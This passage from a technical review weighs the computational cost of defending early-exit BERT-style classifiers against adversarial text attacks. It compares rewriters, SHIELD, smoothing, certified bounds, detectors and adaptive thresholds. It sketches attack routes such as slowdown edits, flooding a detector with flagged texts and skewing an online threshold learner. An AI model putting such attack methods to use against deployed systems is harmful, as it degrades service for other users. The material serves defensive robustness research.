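Let one full run be the work of putting one text through every layer. A model with speed-up s then spends 1/s of a full run on an average text. If a defence costs k more full runs and the owner uses it on a share f of the texts, the average cost is 1/s + f·k. This stays below one full run only if:

f < (1 − 1/s) / k

At PABEE's average speed-up of 1.57, classifying a text takes 0.64 of the computation of a full run, so early exit saves 0.36 of a run per text. To stay within that saving, a defence that covers every text can use at most 0.36 of a full run, or a little over four of twelve layers. A defence that takes ten full runs, such as classifying ten altered copies, can cover at most 3.6% of texts. Even at a speed-up of 3, that limit rises only to 6.7%.

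This comparison may be too harsh on early exit, because it sets a defended early-exit model against an undefended full-depth one. Full-depth ALBERT's accuracy was below 10% under TextFooler, so it needs a defence too. If both models get the same ten-run defence on every text, the early-exit model uses the equivalent of 10.64 full runs per text and the full-depth model uses 11. Early exit still saves 0.36 of a run, but that is only 3% of the total. If the defence reruns the classifier itself, each rerun can also exit early, and the saving stays at 36%.

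### Raising patience or setting a minimum depth

The simplest defence is to make the model stop later, by raising the patience or ignoring all exits before a chosen layer. Neither change can fail the break-even test, because neither can make the model slower than a full-depth one. But no published study appears to have tested either as a defence on its own. The closest evidence comes from adversarially trained models, which kept more accuracy under TextFooler with a patience of 2 than with a patience of 6.

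A minimum depth should help most with an entropy or confidence threshold, because such a threshold can stop a text at a shallow exit that is confidently wrong. Bajpai and Hanawal (2025), in *Beyond Greedy Exits*, found that the layer-4 exit of a 24-layer BERT gave the wrong class a probability above 0.7 on about 12% of ordinary QNLI inputs. A minimum depth of 8 would keep these inputs in the network for at least four more layers, but it would also limit the speed-up to a factor of 3. It would not help against an attack like SAME+, which already sends most texts to the last layer.

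Raising the patience doesn't protect speed either. In the SlowBERT tests, it made the computation per query more predictable but increased it for both ordinary and attacked texts.

More computation makes some large language models harder to attack, although they spend it on longer written reasoning rather than on more layers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer, without adversarial training. In many of their tests, the attacks' success rate fell towards zero, though there were important exceptions. Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 can benefit too, but only while the reasoning is hidden. When attackers could read the intermediate steps, more reasoning consistently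 made the models less robust. The value of extra computation can therefore depend on what the attacker sees, but these results don't show that a classifier gains from running more layers.

### Cleaning the text with a chatbot

Coalson and colleagues tested whether cleaning the input text could undo WAFFLE's edits. They took 50 attacked texts from each of MNLI and QQP, pasted them into ChatGPT with the prompt "Can you fix all of these?", and ran their PastFuture models on the corrected texts.

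| Task | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, cleaned | Average exit, attacked | Average exit, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 54% | 66% | 11.5 | 7.5 |
| QQP | 56% | 80% | 9.6 | 7.1 |

Cleaning the altered texts with ChatGPT restored speed more fully than accuracy. On the full test sets, the same kind of model ran about 6.5 layers on unaltered MNLI texts and 6.3 on unaltered QQP texts, so cleaning recovered roughly three quarters or more of the lost speed. Accuracy on unaltered texts was 86% on MNLI and 92% on QQP, well above the accuracy after cleaning. The cleaning test used only 50 texts per task, so the accuracy gains amount to six more correct answers on MNLI and twelve on QQP.

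Grammarly barely helped, even though Coalson and colleagues accepted every error correction it offered. Accuracy rose by two to four points, or one or two texts, and the average exit moved by at most 0.1 layers. They seem to have swapped the starting values for the two tasks, but this doesn't affect the conclusion. The result also counts against their suggestion that mismatched subjects and verbs cause much of the delay. If so, a grammar checker should have recovered some of the speed. ChatGPT may have helped because it also replaces odd words, such as "Install" in "Install Olympus".

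Coalson and colleagues didn't run the cleaner on unaltered texts, so the harm to ordinary inputs is unknown. On CoLA it would be severe, because correcting a sentence removes the errors that the classifier is supposed to detect. They also created the attacked texts before adding the cleaner. An attacker who knew about the cleaner could search for edits that survive it, and they warn that relying on a chatbot outside the owner's control may leave room for stronger attacks.

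They acknowledge that the cleaning takes longer than the classifier it protects, and describe it as a way to explore the cause of the slowdown. As an in-house alternative, they suggest Vicuna-13B, an open chatbot with 13 billion parameters, nearly 120 times as many as BERT-base. The chatbot has to read the text and then write it out again, so cleaning one text takes very roughly as much computation as 240 full runs of BERT-base. At a speed-up of 1.57, exiting early saves enough computation to clean about one text in 660.

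Asking the chatbot for the label directly would take less work, but it isn't always more accurate. In preliminary tests, Wang and Lin found that Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Phi-3 (3.8 billion) did worse on unaltered text than fine-tuned models of BERT's size. Newer chatbots may well do better, in which case there would be little reason to use the small classifier on the texts that the owner sends for cleaning.

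### A rewriter trained for the job

A smaller model can learn to reverse an attack. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) left the classifier unchanged and trained T5, a model that turns one text into another, to recover the original texts from versions that TextFooler had altered. The training data paired every intermediate version from TextFooler's word-by-word search with the original. It also paired unaltered texts with themselves, so that the rewriter would learn to leave them alone.

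The rewriter raised the share of TextFooler attacks that failed against a full-depth BERT on SST-2 from 4.8% to 24.0%, while accuracy on ordinary text fell only from 92.4% to 92.0%. With an ALBERT classifier that was not used in its training, it raised the share from 4.2% to 19.0%. On MNLI, a different task, a rewriter trained on film reviews raised the share only from 1.1% to 2.8%, while one trained on MNLI raised it to 16.1%.

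A large language model can do the rewriting without such training. In *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024), this method improved a classifier's performance under attack by more than 65%, but a larger rewriter takes more computation to run.

Gupta and colleagues measured the effect of size directly. The table shows the share of attacks that failed on SST-2, averaged over TextFooler and four other attacks.

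| Rewriter | Parameters | Attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 20.4% |
| T5-small | 60 million | 21.9% |
| T5-base | 220 million | 29.4% |
| T5-large | 770 million | 37.8% |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 45.9% |

T5-small, the only rewriter smaller than BERT-base, gained just 1.5 points. The rewriters that gave substantial protection were at least twice the size of the classifier.

The T5-base system took 95 milliseconds per text, while SHIELD, a defence that needs only one pass through BERT, took 22 milliseconds. The rewriter therefore adds about 73 milliseconds per text, the time of 3.3 full BERT runs. At a speed-up of 1.57, early exits save enough time to run the rewriter on at most 11% of texts, but Gupta and colleagues designed it to run on every text.

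An attacker might also target the rewriter. Gupta and colleagues think this would be difficult because the attacker never sees the rewriter's output scores, but they didn't test this.

### Several classifiers on one backbone

An ensemble of five separate BERT models must run all five on each text. *SHIELD* (Le, Park and Lee, 2022) avoids most of this computation by replacing the last layer of a single BERT model with five small classifiers that share the rest of the model. It combines their scores using weights that depend on the text and on random noise. Training also pushes the classifiers to rely on different words. These additions increase BERT's parameters by about 8%, and the method ran three times as fast as ensembles of separate models.

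SHIELD works by disrupting the attacker's search. TextFooler compares candidate edits by their scores, but under SHIELD each edit also changes the model's weights, so the scores are no longer comparable. An edit that moves DeeBERT's exit has a similar effect. In both cases, an attacker could instead search on an ordinary BERT and send the resulting texts to the target model. Le and colleagues state that SHIELD is mainly meant for direct attacks, not for texts transferred from another model.

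In tests by Le and colleagues, SHIELD raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 8% to 26% on short film reviews. Gupta and colleagues retested it on the same data set and found a much smaller gain, from 10.7% to 12.1%. Part of the gap may be because Le and colleagues chose the amount of randomness by testing it against TextFooler and one other attack, and reported their best model.

Nobody appears to have tried this defence on an early-exit model, where every exit would need its own set of five classifiers. With twelve exits, this would roughly double the number of parameters but add little computation, because the new classifiers process one vector per text, whereas BERT's layers process every token. For a text of 20 tokens, they would add about 6% of the computation of a full run, so most of the saving from exiting early would remain. The effect on the exits is harder to predict. PABEE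 stops early only when neighbouring exits agree, so if random weights made their labels change more often, the model would run more layers.

### Averaging over altered copies

Randomised smoothing changes the text rather than the model. It makes many randomly altered copies of the text, classifies each one and combines the predictions. SAFER replaces random words with synonyms, so an attacker's chosen word becomes one of many possibilities. RanMASK hides random words, and Sample Shielding classifies random samples of the text.

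Gupta and colleagues compared several of these defences on a full-depth BERT. Each cell below shows accuracy on ordinary text, followed by the share of TextFooler attacks that failed.

| Defence | SST-2 | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.4 / 4.8 | 83.5 / 1.1 | 94.9 / 18.2 |
| SHIELD | 88.8 / 6.6 | 79.5 / 2.9 | 92.4 / 20.1 |
| SAFER | 89.3 / 8.7 | 78.0 / 1.7 | 91.2 / 15.7 |
| Sample Shielding | 76.8 / 6.6 | 41.4 / 17.5 | 90.8 / 52.6 |
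| Trained rewriter | 92.0 / 24.0 | 83.0 / 16.1 | 94.7 / 73.0 |

SAFER gave almost no protection here. It was also the slowest defence in the comparison, because it averages over a large number of copies. Sample Shielding did well on AG News, where a few words are often enough to identify the topic. On MNLI, where one missing word can change the relation between two sentences, its accuracy without an attack fell almost to 33%, the level of random guessing. Under attack on MNLI, Sample Shielding classified about 7% of all texts correctly and the rewriter about 13%. Sample Shielding kept a slightly larger share of its originally correct answers (17.5% against 16.1%), but it had fewer to begin with.

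### Measured and certified robustness

All of these figures are measured robustness, meaning that one attack failed to find an edit that fools the model. Another attack might still succeed. Certified robustness is a proof that no such edit exists within a defined set. In *MaskPure* (2024), for example, the set is every text that differs from the original in at most d tokens.

Hiding random words can give such a proof. Suppose a review has 20 words and each copy shows only six of them. An attacker who changes one word affects only the 30% of possible copies that show it. If more than 80% of the copies of the original review are classified as "negative", then more than 50% still are after the change, whichever word the attacker picked and whatever replaced it.

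If the attacker changes two words, 52% of the copies show at least one of them, so the proof fails even if every copy of the original gave the right answer. Showing only two words per copy would reduce this to 19.5%, but few reviews can be classified from two words.

The proof also takes a lot of computation. A 20-word review has 38,760 different six-word copies, so the owner has to use a sample to test whether more than 80% of them give the same answer. Even if every sampled copy does, the owner needs 31 of them to be 99.9% confident. That means 31 full runs per text, which the owner could do for only 1.2% of the texts.

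This argument does not depend on the classifier running all its layers, so it also holds for an early-exit model. The same argument limits how much an edit can slow the model. With twelve layers and a patience of 6, an edit can delay a copy's exit by at most five layers, and only 30% of the copies show the changed word, so the average depth per copy can rise by at most 1.5 layers.

### A certificate that costs nothing at inference

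Some certified methods do their work during training. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, allow the attacker to replace each word with any of up to eight neighbours. A 20-word sentence then has as many as 9²⁰ versions, about 12 billion billion, so nobody can test them all. Instead, they limit how much any replacement can change the output. If δ is the change in the input vectors, their bound for output i is:

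|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

M limits the first derivatives of the output, which measure how steeply it changes. T limits the second derivatives, which measure how quickly that steepness changes. Training uses the usual loss plus penalties for large M and T. A prediction is certified if the bound is too small for another class to overtake the correct one.

The formula doesn't support Bouri and colleagues' claim that their certificate is tighter than that of an earlier method that used only M. M already limits the steepness everywhere, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second can only loosen it. With a single input, M = 0.4, T = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, the first term limits the change to at most 0.2, while the full formula allows 0.3. Separately, the penalty on T may still make the trained model more robust.

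The paper's headline result is 90.7% "certified robust accuracy" on Yahoo questions. The same number appears in its results as a convolutional network's accuracy under PSO, a word-substitution attack, on 1,000 texts that the network had classified correctly before the attack, so the figure is measured rather than certified. The network's accuracy on ordinary text was only 63.3%, compared with 72.6% after standard training, so it was right under attack on about 57% of all texts.

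The earlier method scored 67.3% under the same attack, and its ordinary accuracy was 72.8%. If its score, like the new method's, counts only texts it classified correctly before the attack, it was correct on 49% of all texts, and the new method is better at 57%. But every competing method in the comparison scored below its own ordinary accuracy, as we would expect if those scores counted all texts. In that case, the earlier method would be ahead, by 67% to 57%.

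Bouri and colleagues derive the bound for convolutional networks and LSTMs, an older design that reads a text word by word, but not for BERT. If a version for early-exit transformers existed, it would add no computation to each query, so exiting early would save as much computation as it does without the defence.

Extra computation during training matters less because the owner can spread it over all later queries. In Wang and Lin's tests, the slowest method made training RoBERTa take 6.3 times as long on a small version of SST-2 and 10.2 times as long on MRPC. The SST-2 training used four passes over 6,920 texts. If training on a text once takes about as much computation as three full runs of the model, the method adds roughly 440,000 full runs. A model that saves 0.36 of a run per query would make up for this after about 1.2 million queries.

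### Moving vectors back towards clean data

Purification can also work on the vectors inside the network. Nguyen Minh and Luu (2022), in *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, train a generative model on the vectors of ordinary texts. They then replace each new text's vector with the closest one this model can produce and classify that, without retraining the classifier. The idea is that an attacked text has an unusual vector, and moving it back to where ordinary texts lie undoes the damage.

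In *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, Dang and Ma (2026) add a test to select which vectors to correct. One network learns how common each region of the vector space is among clean texts and flags vectors from rare regions. A second step moves the flagged vectors back to common regions along the shortest path. Across three data sets, they report the best robustness so far and slightly higher accuracy on ordinary text.

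This should work against slowdown attacks in principle, because Coalson and colleagues suspect that WAFFLE works by making texts unlike the training data. But both methods correct a text's vector before it reaches the model's only classifier. If that vector comes from the last layer, the model has already run every layer, and early exit saves nothing. An early-exit version could correct the vector at every exit, which would need a separate model of clean data for each layer, or correct it once at a shallow layer and pass the result to the remaining layers. If that single correction ran on every text, it could take no more than about four layers' worth of computation per text.

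### Defending only suspicious texts

An owner can make a defence that needs a lot of computation practical by running it only on texts that look attacked. The table lists the estimates above, for a model with a speed-up of 1.57.

| Defence | Extra full runs | Largest affordable share of texts |
|---|---|---|
| SHIELD at every exit | 0.06 | all |
| T5-base rewriter | 3.3 | 11% |
| Five full-depth models instead of one | 4 | 9% |
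| Ten altered copies | 10 | 3.6% |
| 31 copies with hidden words | 31 | 1.2% |
| Chatbot with 13 billion parameters | 240 | 0.15% |

ADFAR trains a detector for attacked texts and randomises only those. In Gupta and colleagues' comparison, it came second to the rewriter on SST-2. TextFooler attacks failed against it 19.5% of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary text was 89.9%.

The detector has to be very accurate to preserve the saving. Suppose the defence takes ten runs, 1% of the texts are attacks and the detector finds all of them. To stay within the 3.6% limit, it can wrongly flag no more than about 2.7% of ordinary texts. The detector also has to use little computation because it runs on every text, and a full run of its own would eliminate the saving.

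The exit layer can be used to flag suspicious texts without extra computation. The owner could send only the texts that reach the last layer to the defence. For PABEE at patience 6, this would be at most about one ordinary text in eight, which leaves room for a defence of about 2.9 runs. This rule would catch many slowdown attacks but miss texts that cause a confident, wrong prediction at an early exit.

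A detector also gives the attacker a new target. Any text strange enough to be flagged triggers the extra computation, even if it neither fools the classifier nor delays its exits. With a ten-run defence, a flagged text takes about 17 times as much computation as the average ordinary text, whereas an ordinary slowdown attack on the same model can raise computation to at most 1.57 times that average. An attacker who supplies 3.6% of the traffic can therefore cancel out the saving in computation from early exits by repeatedly sending a few misspelled sentences.

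Attacks on accuracy would also trigger the extra computation. TextFooler needed an average of 115 queries per text against ADFAR. If a detector flagged every query and each one required ten runs, the owner would have to do more than 1,100 full runs of the model for an average attempt to change one answer.

The owner can limit the damage by storing results for repeated texts and by capping how many texts receive the defence each minute. But once an attacker reaches the cap, the system must either refuse suspicious texts or classify them without the defence.

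### Adjusting the exit threshold online

Changing the exit rule as texts arrive takes much less computation. Bajpai and Hanawal's method, UAT, gives each exit two scores, the usual confidence and a small extra layer's estimate of how reliable that confidence is. A text exits when the product of the two scores reaches a threshold τ.

UAT chooses τ from ten values between 0.5 and 1. It treats them like slot machines with unknown payouts, a setting known as a multi-armed bandit. After each text, it records a reward:

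reward = confidence × reliability − λ · exit layer

For the t-th text, it picks the threshold with the highest value of:

average reward + γ · √(ln t / number of times used)

The second term favours thresholds that UAT has rarely tried. The process does not need the correct labels, so it can continue for as long as the model is in use.

On a 24-layer BERT, UAT had an average speed-up of 1.85, compared with 1.53 for PABEE. Its accuracy on SST-2 was 95.8%, slightly above the full model's 95.2%. Bajpai and Hanawal tested UAT's robustness on unfamiliar kinds of image and on images with random noise, but not against an attacker. At the highest noise level, UAT scored 125.5 on image captioning, close to the full model's 128.6 and well above the 104.5 of BEEM, an early-exit method with a fixed threshold.

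Random noise is a much weaker test than an attack, because an attacker searches for the changes that do the most harm. UAT's protection depends on the reliability score, and an attacker could also search for texts on which that score is wrong.

Learning from live traffic may also create a weakness that fixed thresholds don't have. In Bajpai and Hanawal's settings, the penalty for running all 24 layers is only 0.01, so a gain of one percentage point in confidence is enough to justify running the whole network. An attacker could send many texts on which the early exits have low confidence but the last one has fairly high confidence. High thresholds would then earn better rewards, so UAT would use them more often and other people's texts would take longer too. The attack would work best soon after the model goes into service, because each new text barely changes the averages later.
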